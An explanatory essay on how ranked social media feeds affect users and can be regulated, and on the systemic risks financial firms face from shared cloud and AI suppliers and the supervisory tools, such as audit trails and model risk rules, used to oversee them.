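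Creators have more to lose by leaving a platform than ordinary users do. Someone with a million followers on TikTok would have to persuade them one by one to follow on YouTube. Creators also adapt their work to the ranking. In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments and other interactions. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% as a result. If Facebook had changed the weights back, the party would still have had a staff and an audience used to negative posts.

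Advertisers can leave more easily, but their leaving matters less than one might expect. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook in July 2020, yet Facebook's third-quarter revenue was still 22% higher than a year before. Its 100 largest advertisers provided only 16% of its revenue, and millions of small businesses relied on it to find customers. Twitter depended more on big brands, and Musk said in July 2023 that its advertising revenue had dropped by about half.

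Platforms have a financial reason to keep ranking their feeds. Advertising brought in about $160 billion of Meta's $164 billion revenue in 2024, and people who spend more time on Facebook or Instagram see more adverts. But turning off the ranking doesn't necessarily cost money at first. In 2021 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described an internal Facebook test from 2018 in which the company turned off the ranking for a small fraction of users. These users hid 50% more posts and spent longer scrolling to find something interesting, so they saw more adverts. Facebook presumably expected annoyed users to leave eventually.

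### What happened when researchers changed the feed

A longer experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023, had a different result. Before the American election of 2020, the researchers worked with Meta to randomly assign more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either the usual ranked feed or one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people with the newest-first feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a ninth less on Instagram, and some moved to other apps.

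On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms it contained more political posts and more posts from sources the researchers classed as untrustworthy. Going back to newest-first order also undoes anything the ranking did to push down bad posts. The change had no detectable effect on political polarisation or political knowledge.

In 2024, a group led by Chhandak Bagchi disputed whether this result applies to Facebook's normal feed. Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its systems, many of them meant to limit misinformation. The group estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by at least 24% while those changes were in place, so the comparison group was using a ranked feed with less untrustworthy news than usual. The experiment is still a valid test of that version of the feed, because people were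 assigned to feeds at random. But it is weak evidence about how the ranking performs under normal conditions, and outsiders couldn't have kept Meta from changing the system during the study.

The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if Facebook stopped ranking everyone's feeds. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, and publishers still wrote posts to do well in them. If everyone switched to chronological feeds, publishers might post more often, since that is the easiest way to stay near the top.

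Researchers have since found a way to change a feed without the company's help. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored posts as they loaded, and the extension moved those expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Over ten days, seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. The researchers compared this with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. We don't know how long the effect lasted, but the experiment shows that someone other than the platform can rank a feed while users keep their accounts and contacts.

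The most direct evidence on switching a feed's algorithm on and off comes from "The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm", which Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more with the platform and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other party didn't change.

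Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. The researchers offer a good explanation. The ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users started to follow those activists. When these users return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts because it shows them everyone they follow. To undo the algorithm's influence, they would also have to go through the accounts they follow and decide which ones they would have followed anyway.

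This doesn't quite prove that the effects are irreversible. The researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Those who switched it on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to influence. The experiment also took place before X introduced its Grok-based model. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that switching the algorithm off will undo its effects on users.

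### The attempt to switch off TikTok in the United States

In April 2024 the United States passed a law that gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. Congress worried that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok after the deadline would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so in theory the fines could reach $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025.

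TikTok went offline in the United States late the next evening and came back about half a day later, when President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. He signed an order to do so on 20 January. Apple and Google waited until mid-February to put the app back in their stores, after the government assured them it wouldn't penalise them. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, then extended the delay several times.

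Shutting down TikTok was technically easy, and the government had clear legal authority to do it, but hardly any politician wanted to be responsible for taking the app away from so many people. Before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of users had signed up for another Chinese app, RedNote, but interest in it dropped once TikTok returned. The shutdown lasted half a day, which was far too short to show whether Americans could manage without TikTok.

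In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a new joint venture. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture licensed ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and said it would retrain it on American users' data. The law had therefore changed who controlled the feed, but it did not remove the feed or replace the technology behind it. Congress had asked for a sale, so this may have been what it wanted. But critics questioned whether the licence complied with the law, which forbade ByteDance and the venture to cooperate on the algorithm.

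Other governments have gone further. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there, and the ban was still in force five years later. Many of those users moved to Instagram and YouTube, which offered similar short videos with their own opaque rankings. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block X for defying court orders. The block lasted until October, when X had complied and paid its fines. A government willing to anger users can evidently switch off a large platform in its own country. Getting rid of ranked feeds in general is much harder, because users tend to move to another one.

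### What European law requires

The European Union has tried to let users opt out of personalized ranking without leaving the platform. Since August 2023, its Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, assess the risks their systems pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling, which means relying on what the platform has inferred about the user. This version doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular in the user's region.

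Researchers can get data that the published code leaves out. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator, which can require a platform to provide internal data for a study of risks to society. The detailed rules mention data used to personalise recommendations and the results of a platform's own experiments. Those results are valuable because a company that tests each change on thousands of users often already knows what the change does. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, so what researchers can get depends largely on how readily regulators accept that argument.

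Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it issued its first DSA fine, €120 million, against X for misleading users with paid verification badges, keeping an inadequate archive of adverts and obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranked posts, but in January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the switch to a Grok-based recommender. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling and the highly personalised feed, and suggested that TikTok might have to change both, which would go well beyond disclosure.

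The law lets regulators ask a court to restrict access to a platform, initially for four weeks, but only if a serious violation continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. These conditions make the power of little use against a feed that is merely addictive or biased.

A platform can also offer an alternative feed but make it hard to use. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but they hid the option and returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. After the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to make the option easy to find and to remember the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

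Little public evidence exists on how many Europeans use these options, and the DSA doesn't expressly require platforms to publish the number. The experiment on X gives a rough indication for the United States, where 24% of participants were using the chronological feed before the experiment began. X puts that feed behind a tab at the top of the screen, so I expect the share to be lower on platforms that put the option inside a menu.

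If few people turned off profiling in their feeds, that wouldn't prove they prefer it. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Most users who saw the question refused, although few had looked for a setting before. A regulator could find out what people want from their feeds by having platforms ask each user once, in plain words, and publish the answers.

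## What happens when many financial firms depend on the same few suppliers?

A bank may not know every company it depends on. It might buy a program from a software firm that rents an AI model from a developer, which in turn rents computers from a cloud provider (a company that runs data centres for others). Several banks can rely on the same cloud provider this way, even if some of them never chose it.

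### The chain behind a bank's chat assistant

Suppose a customer tells the assistant in her bank's app that someone has stolen her card. The assistant's software sends her message to a language model, which interprets it as a request to block the card. The model runs in a cloud provider's data centre, probably on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. If the software, the model or the cloud fails, she can't block her card through the assistant. If TSMC's factories closed, the chips already in the data centre would keep working, but some months later the bank would notice higher prices and a lack of spare capacity.

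The table shows three invented banks with such an assistant.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for the assistant | Supplier P | Supplier Q | Its own |
| Language model | M | N | M |
| Cloud the bank rents | C | D | D |
| Cloud that runs the model | C | C | C |

Banks 2 and 3 have no contract with cloud C, and Bank 2 shares neither software nor a model with the others. Still, if C fails, all three assistants stop. Bank 2 could find out about C by asking its supplier, but only someone who has all three banks' lists can see that they share the same weakness.

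The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar concerns from industry members, who do not speak for the Bank. They noted that shared dependencies can make several firms fail together even if their AI models differ. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

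Most financial firms don't train their own language models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms had built internal workflows on other companies' models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total 168%, so many firms use more than one developer. Those firms may have a substitute if one developer's model becomes unavailable, but may not if they use one model for customer service and another for coding. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of firms. The survey covered 350 financial firms around the world, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), so it can't show how dependent any one country is.

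### Aladdin and the charge of herding

A cloud provider supplies computing power, but BlackRock's Aladdin also supplies estimates that investors act on. For an ordinary bond, the basic calculation uses duration, a measure of how sensitive the bond's price is to interest rates. If rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with a duration of seven years loses about 7% of its value, so a fund with £100 million of such bonds loses about £7 million. Aladdin estimates the effect of many kinds of shock on every holding, including ones that are harder to model, such as homeowners repaying their mortgages early when rates fall, and then adds up the results for the whole portfolio.

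In 2013 *The Economist* estimated that investors used BlackRock's Aladdin platform to monitor about $15 trillion, or 7% of the world's financial assets. In 2020 the *Financial Times* found $21.6 trillion on the platform from just a third of its 240 clients, which included the fund managers Vanguard and State Street. BlackRock doesn't control most of this money, and the totals include both clients who run their whole business on Aladdin and those who only use its risk reports.

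Critics worry that investors who look at the same estimates will buy and sell at the same time. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same bonds, and each must keep its estimated loss in a bad month to £50 million or less. As long as the platform estimates that loss at 5%, all ten comply. After a turbulent week, the estimate rises to 8%. Each fund can now hold only £625 million, so together they have to sell £3.75 billion. The sales push down the price, and the lower price may raise the estimate again.

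BlackRock usually replies that Aladdin provides information and clients make the decisions, using their own assumptions and limits. In the example, a fund with a limit of £100 million would not need to sell. An insurer that plans to keep its bonds until they mature might also ignore a temporary fall. BlackRock's reply is only partly convincing, because clients that can change the assumptions may not do so.

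A better defence is that investors would probably react alike without Aladdin. Rival risk models use the same market prices, so most of their estimates would also rise after a turbulent week. Splitting the ten funds among five platforms would help only if the platforms produced different risk estimates. A supervisor with access to trading records could test whether Aladdin makes investors act alike by comparing how similarly they trade before and after joining it.

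The platform could also stop working. While it was down, many investors would struggle to measure their risk or send orders, even if their strategies were very different.

### How concentrated are British firms' suppliers?

The October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA shows that British financial firms increasingly get their AI from outside suppliers. Third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Their share of the systems that firms rated highly material rose faster, from 35% to 53% in two years. Ten firms reported most of these systems, so the 53% mostly reflects the choices of a few large firms.

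Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. But Wraight notes that the number of highly material systems rose, and because a larger share of them came from third parties, the number of important third-party systems must have risen too. The lower percentage therefore doesn't show that firms depend less on suppliers for important work. Part of the increase in numbers may reflect the larger number of respondents.

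According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54%. The comparable figures in the Bank of England's 2024 survey were 73% and 44%, although the categories differed slightly. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

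Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

It ranges from almost 0, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The combined share of the top three isn't enough to calculate the index exactly, but it does set limits:

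| | Share of top three | Lowest possible index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | 79% | 2,080 | 6,241 |
| Access to AI models | 54% | 972 | 2,916 |

The index is lowest if the top three suppliers have equal shares and all the others are tiny, and highest if one supplier has almost all of the top three's combined share. For cloud computing, where that combined share is 79%, the minimum is 3 × 26.3², or about 2,080. Cloud computing is therefore highly concentrated however the three providers divide their share, while the supply of models could be above or below the threshold for high concentration.

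This index counts a contract for a payment system the same as a contract for a tool that summarises meetings. It also leaves out dependence further down the supply chain. Two of the three invented banks rent cloud D and only one rents cloud C, so D looks like the bigger danger, but only a failure of C would stop all three assistants. And a supplier with a small market share can still cause widespread damage if its product can disable the computers it runs on.

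### What happened when suppliers failed

CrowdStrike sells security software that starts up with the computer and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all computers running Windows.

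In finance, staff at several large banks couldn't log in, the London Stock Exchange's news service couldn't publish company announcements, and customers of the South African bank Capitec had trouble paying. The big stock exchanges kept trading. Cognetryx, a technology company, cites losses of roughly $1.15 billion for the banking industry. That matches an estimate by the insurance analysts Parametrix, but the estimate covered only the 500 largest American companies, so banks' worldwide losses were probably higher.

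On 20 October 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database in Virginia became unreachable. Computers find each other by looking up names in a directory, and AWS had several programs updating this directory independently, so that one could carry on if another failed. One program ran late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the directory with no addresses for the database. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase suspended trading, according to Cognetryx. Customers of the British banks Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland also had trouble reaching their accounts.

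Microsoft and Google have had similar failures. Nine days after the AWS outage, a faulty change to the settings of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, took down websites around the world, including NatWest's, though the bank's mobile app still worked. In June 2025 Google's cloud copied a faulty set of rules to its data centres worldwide within seconds, and the programs that read the rules crashed. Keeping copies in several regions doesn't help if all of them receive the same bad instruction. This happened to the Australian pension fund UniSuper in May 2024, when Google accidentally deleted the fund's cloud account along with the copies in both of its locations, though UniSuper also had backups with another provider.

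| Incident | Time to recover | What slowed recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UniSuper, May 2024 | About a week before members could log in | Rebuilding the systems from backups |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Six days for 97% of machines | Repairs by hand |
| Google, June 2025 | About two hours in most regions | Programs restarting all at once |
| AWS, October 2025 | About 15 hours | A backlog in starting new servers |
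| Microsoft, October 2025 | More than eight hours | Restoring settings gradually to avoid overload |

In some of these cases, the supplier fixed the original mistake long before its customers recovered. AWS restored the missing addresses in under three hours, but other systems had fallen so far behind that full recovery took another 12 hours. A bank that plans only for the time its supplier needs to find a fault will therefore underestimate how long recovery takes.

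None of these failures caused a financial crisis. Most lasted hours, markets stayed open, and customers eventually got their money. This is reassuring about short outages, but we can't infer from it how the system would cope if a large cloud provider were down for a week or if corrupted records made it unclear who owned what.

### Are large suppliers more reliable?

Banks' own computers also fail. Nine large British banks and building societies told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025, or about 40 hours per firm per year. The total includes partial failures and some that suppliers caused, so it isn't a fair measure of how reliable banks' own computers are, but it shows that keeping everything in-house would not necessarily be safer. A large cloud provider can afford more engineers and more spare equipment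 than almost any bank.

More reliable suppliers can make the whole system more fragile. Suppose ten banks run their own data centres, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. Two or more will be down together for about two hours a year, and three or more for less than a minute. If all ten then move to one cloud that is down for only five hours a year, each bank's customers lose 15 fewer hours of service, but all ten banks are down together for those five hours. Someone with accounts at two of the banks could almost always use at least one before the move, but now can't use either during those five hours.

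This example makes the old arrangement look safer than it was, because it assumes the banks' failures were unrelated. Banks with separate data centres may run the same software, and the CrowdStrike update crashed computers in banks' own offices too.

A bank can protect itself against outages by keeping a duplicate system with another provider, but the duplicate may cost more than it saves the bank. In an invented example, a bank's cloud service has one five-hour outage a year, and each hour costs the bank £1 million. A duplicate costs £8 million a year. It takes an hour to start and works nine times out of ten, so it cuts the average outage to 1.4 hours and saves the bank £3.6 million a year, less than half its cost. But if each hour also costs customers, shops and other banks £2 million, the total saving is £10.8 million, and the duplicate is worth having. A bank that considers only its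 own losses will spend too little on backups, which is a good argument for regulation.

A backup can cover only a bank's basic services. The British bank Monzo runs its main systems on AWS and keeps a much simpler version on Google's cloud that can take card payments, send transfers and show balances. Monzo says the backup costs about 1% as much to run as the main system. Monzo is a young bank that wrote most of its own software, and an older bank might find it harder to separate a few basic services from the rest. Still, the example suggests that banks may be able to protect themselves against a cloud failure without paying for two full systems.

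Duplicates can also create faults. The AWS outage began when two copies of a safety mechanism interfered with each other. The simplest backups may therefore be the safest as well as the cheapest, provided the bank tests them regularly.

### Exit plans, impact tolerances and rescue by another firm

An exit plan sets out how a firm would leave a supplier without interrupting its important services. It has to specify where the data would go, which contracts and programs would change, who would do the work and how long it would take. A plan can easily miss problems, such as a file format the new supplier can't read. A firm can find many of them by moving one small service and running it elsewhere for a while.

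Some firms are trying to keep the ability to switch AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes how firms can put a layer of software between their cyber-defence tools and the underlying models, which makes it easier to compare models and swap one for another. Firms still have to test each new model.

According to Wraight, the trade body techUK argues that British financial firms need control and choice but "don’t need to own the tech stack to be sovereign". That seems right about ownership, since a British supplier can have an outage as easily as an American one. But a choice of suppliers only helps firms that can switch between them, and untested exit plans suggest that many aren't sure they can.

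Exit plans work best when one firm leaves at a time. Suppose a cloud provider with 40% of the market shuts down, and its rivals, with the other 60%, can expand by a tenth. They can take in 6 of the 40 percentage points, and the remaining customers have no provider until someone builds more data centres. Switching providers also takes months, so an exit plan does little for a bank during a 15-hour outage.

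For shorter interruptions, British regulators require banks, insurers and some other firms to set impact tolerances. An impact tolerance is the longest an important service can be disrupted before the disruption causes intolerable harm to customers or endangers the financial system. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must never be unable to make payments for more than 24 hours. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. This shifts attention from preventing failures to limiting how long they last. A 24-hour limit would allow for an outage like the one at AWS but not a week-long one like UniSuper's.

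Each firm sets its own tolerance for disruption, which is a weakness when many firms fail together. If one bank can't make payments for 20 hours, its customers can borrow money from friends or use an account elsewhere. If ten banks are down for the same 20 hours, each is within its own limit, but the harm may be far more than ten times as great. Supervisors therefore also have to consider how much disruption the whole system can bear.

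When a firm can't recover in time, another might temporarily provide its basic services, an approach the Bank of England calls "enhanced recovery". For instance, another bank might let the failed bank's customers withdraw up to £200 a day and pay their bills. The second bank would need a recent copy of the customers' balances in a format it could read, legal permission to use it, and enough staff and computers to serve the extra customers. American banks have done some of this preparation through an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Every night, members store encrypted copies of customer account data in a standard format, separately from their main systems.

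Enhanced recovery is most promising when a cyberattack or a botched upgrade disables one bank. It is much less useful when a shared supplier fails, because the bank that is supposed to help may be down too. Two banks that want to back each other up should therefore check that they don't depend on the same cloud provider, including through their software suppliers.

### What supervisors can demand from suppliers

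Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left banks to check their own suppliers. That works badly with a very large supplier, because one customer has little power over it and sees only its own part of the risk. The European Union and Britain now also oversee some suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to report serious incidents, test their systems, prepare exit strategies for critical services, and keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. Supervisors can combine these registers to find a shared dependency like the three invented banks' reliance on cloud C. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* reports that the European authorities have designated 19 suppliers as critical. The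 list includes the big cloud providers and data companies such as Bloomberg, but not CrowdStrike.

European supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that withholds information, but not one that merely rejects their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier. It is hard to imagine an authority doing this to a large cloud provider on short notice, because the order could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

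Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury designated the first four suppliers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, in July 2026, nine months after the AWS outage. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). They must also keep regulators and the firms that rely on them informed during an incident, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for failures.

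National Law Review points out that British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. That boundary could be awkward for a worldwide cloud, since the trouble British bank customers had in October 2025 began with a database in Virginia. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* lists rules on supply chain risk among a designated supplier's duties. Those rules should let regulators ask about such a database if a British service depends on it, though how much they learn will depend on how far down the chain they insist on going.

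None of the first four companies designated specialises in language models, although Google and Microsoft supply them. Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but said that the government may need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Whether the government should add them depends on what financial firms use the models for. If OpenAI's models stopped working tomorrow, many banks would lose coding and research tools that they could do without for a day. The case for designating OpenAI would be much stronger if banks used its models to decide which payments to block.

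Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury has since added these five firms, bringing the total to nine. This needs official confirmation, because Wraight's article on the survey, published eight days later, mentions only the first four. If BlackRock is on the list, regulators can ask how quickly it could restore Aladdin after a failure. But the oversight covers only resilience, so Aladdin could still meet the rules if it never went down but led every client to sell on the same day.

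## How can supervisors see what the systems are doing?

Supervisors would need to see everyone's orders to catch Aladdin's clients all selling on the same day. In American and European markets they mostly can, at least afterwards. They can also press banks to examine their models, and can hold managers responsible for failures. But they can't tell from an order record why a program placed the order, or from a file on one bank's model what other banks' models will do.

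### Following one order

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of every order in American shares and share options. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, traces it to the Flash Crash of 2010, which regulators took almost five months to explain. Investigators then had to merge records from separate systems, a slow process that was prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American share markets.)

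Suppose the pension fund buys its half a million shares in New York. This invented table follows one small piece of the purchase.

| Time | Reported by | Event | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker | Receives an order for 500,000 shares from customer K | A1 |
| 10:04:12.300 | Broker | Splits off an order for 1,000 shares | A1, A2 |
| 10:04:12.301 | Broker | Sends it to an exchange | A2, R7 |
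| 10:04:12.290 | Exchange | Accepts it | R7 |
| 10:04:12.950 | Exchange | Matches it with another broker's order | R7, B9 |

Each row shares a code with the next, so the database can join the five reports into one chain, from the customer to the trader on the other side. The exchange seems to accept the order before the broker sends it because their clocks disagree. Brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds. The codes still give the right sequence within a chain, but if two brokers decided to sell a few milliseconds apart, their clocks can't show which decided first.

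The database is too slow to show a crash as it happens. According to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), the finished chains are due by 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade. The operators used to deliver a provisional version after one day, but now do so only if a regulator asks. The CAT also leaves out futures, which another agency supervises. The Flash Crash inspired the CAT, but the official report on the crash found that a large sale of futures had helped to start it, and the CAT would have missed that sale.

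European records identify the program as well as the firm. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and its companion rules, an exchange must keep a record of every order for at least five years. Each record has a decision code for the person or algorithm at the firm that made the investment decision, and an execution code for the one that carried it out. For the pension fund's purchase, the decision code would be blank, because the client decided, and the execution code might be ALGO17. A supervisor who notices strange orders in three shares can check whether ALGO17 sent them all, then require the broker to describe its strategy and limits.

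The EU has no central database of orders, so supervisors have to request order records from each exchange. Only completed trades reach them automatically, by the end of the next working day. Each firm also makes up its own codes for the programs it uses, so if 20 brokers rent the same program from one supplier, it can appear under 20 different codes.

### The dispute over cost and privacy

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was more than $248 million, partly because trading had grown much faster than expected. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Some of the cuts reduce what regulators can see. In March the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete all data more than three years old, although the agency generally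 has five years to seek a penalty.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, owns the database jointly with the exchanges, and brokers have disputed their share of the cost. In 2025 the market maker Citadel Securities persuaded a federal court to strike down the funding arrangement.

In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objects to the database regardless of its cost. She argues that the government shouldn't monitor every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing, and that an official could misuse the records to pursue a personal or political enemy. The SEC had already stopped collecting names, addresses and years of birth, but Peirce points out that the remaining customer codes still belong to individual traders.

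Her objection is serious for private investors but weaker for market makers and other trading firms, which are regulated companies and run the programs that matter most here. Removing the names also does little to hinder research on how programs interact, since it is usually enough to know that the same trader sent two orders. An investigator who needs a name can still ask the broker.

The CAT has itself become hard to replace. Corso (2026), in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*, reports that FINRA closed its older order database in 2021 and that the exchanges have told the SEC there is "no realistic fallback". FINRA (2026) also defends the CAT as essential to oversight. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to keep the system but run it directly, with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC recovers such money through fees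 on the exchanges, so brokers and their customers will probably still pay. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

### How banks check their models

Model risk management lets supervisors see inside a single bank. The bank lists its models in an inventory and has each one tested, normally before use, by people independent enough to be objective. It then keeps checking whether the model's predictions come true. Suppose a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. The bank would expect 40 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number would usually fall between about 28 and 52. If 58 borrowers default, either the model has a fault or conditions have changed, and the bank has to find out which.

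American regulators set out this approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which they replaced in April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The British equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and has no such exclusion.

| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
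|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind | Also methods with qualitative output, such as text |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included if they fit the definition |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's importance |
| If a bank departs from it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No criticism for that alone | Supervisors can challenge the bank |

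The American revision also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs would not have counted as models. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), industry feedback and regulators' comments suggested that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. That is a good reason to lighten the rules for small banks, but not to exclude the newest systems at large ones. Excluding generative AI in Britain would leave out more than half of the AI systems that firms there reported in 2026.

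American banks have to manage the risks of their AI, and regulators can act against unsafe practices. Sources told Reuters in October that regulators were asking banks how they limit, track and shut down AI agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. Examiners can consider, for example, whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. But the framework creates no new requirements (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, 2026), so a bank doesn't break a rule just by failing to keep such records.

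In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from British firms said that validating complex AI by understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer workable. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of the whole system. The Bank also reports that members of its AI Consortium, a group of outside experts, said firms should test both the whole system and its parts, because a supplier can update one part separately. The members added that firms often class generative AI as high risk under SS1/23 whatever they use it for, which makes it hard to apply lighter controls to harmless tools.

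The firms are right that nobody can validate a large language model by reading it, though they have an interest in cheaper checks. Testing results properly is expensive. Suppose a bank tries its complaints assistant on 500 past cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. So the bank can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.6%, but with a million conversations a year, that still allows up to 6,000 errors. To lower that limit to 60 errors a year, the bank would need to test about 50,000 cases without finding an error, and repeat the test after every significant update.

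None of this works for a system missing from the inventory. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a supplier may add AI to a bank's existing software in a routine update, or that employees may use unapproved tools. American state examiners may therefore ask for a bank's software list and records of recent changes even if the bank claims to use no AI.

### What the EU's two laws cover

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI in finance, while MiFID II regulates trading algorithms whether or not they use AI.

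| | AI Act, high-risk systems | MiFID II, algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Financial uses covered | Credit scoring of individuals; risk assessment and pricing of their life and health insurance | Programs that decide whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to trade |
| Not covered | Fraud detection, credit scoring of companies, trading | Lending, insurance, programs that only forward orders |
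| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 3 January 2018 |
| Main duties | Documentation, automatic logs, human oversight | Testing, order limits, records, yearly self-assessment |

The AI Act's duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before the deadline. Before banks use AI to score individuals, they will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

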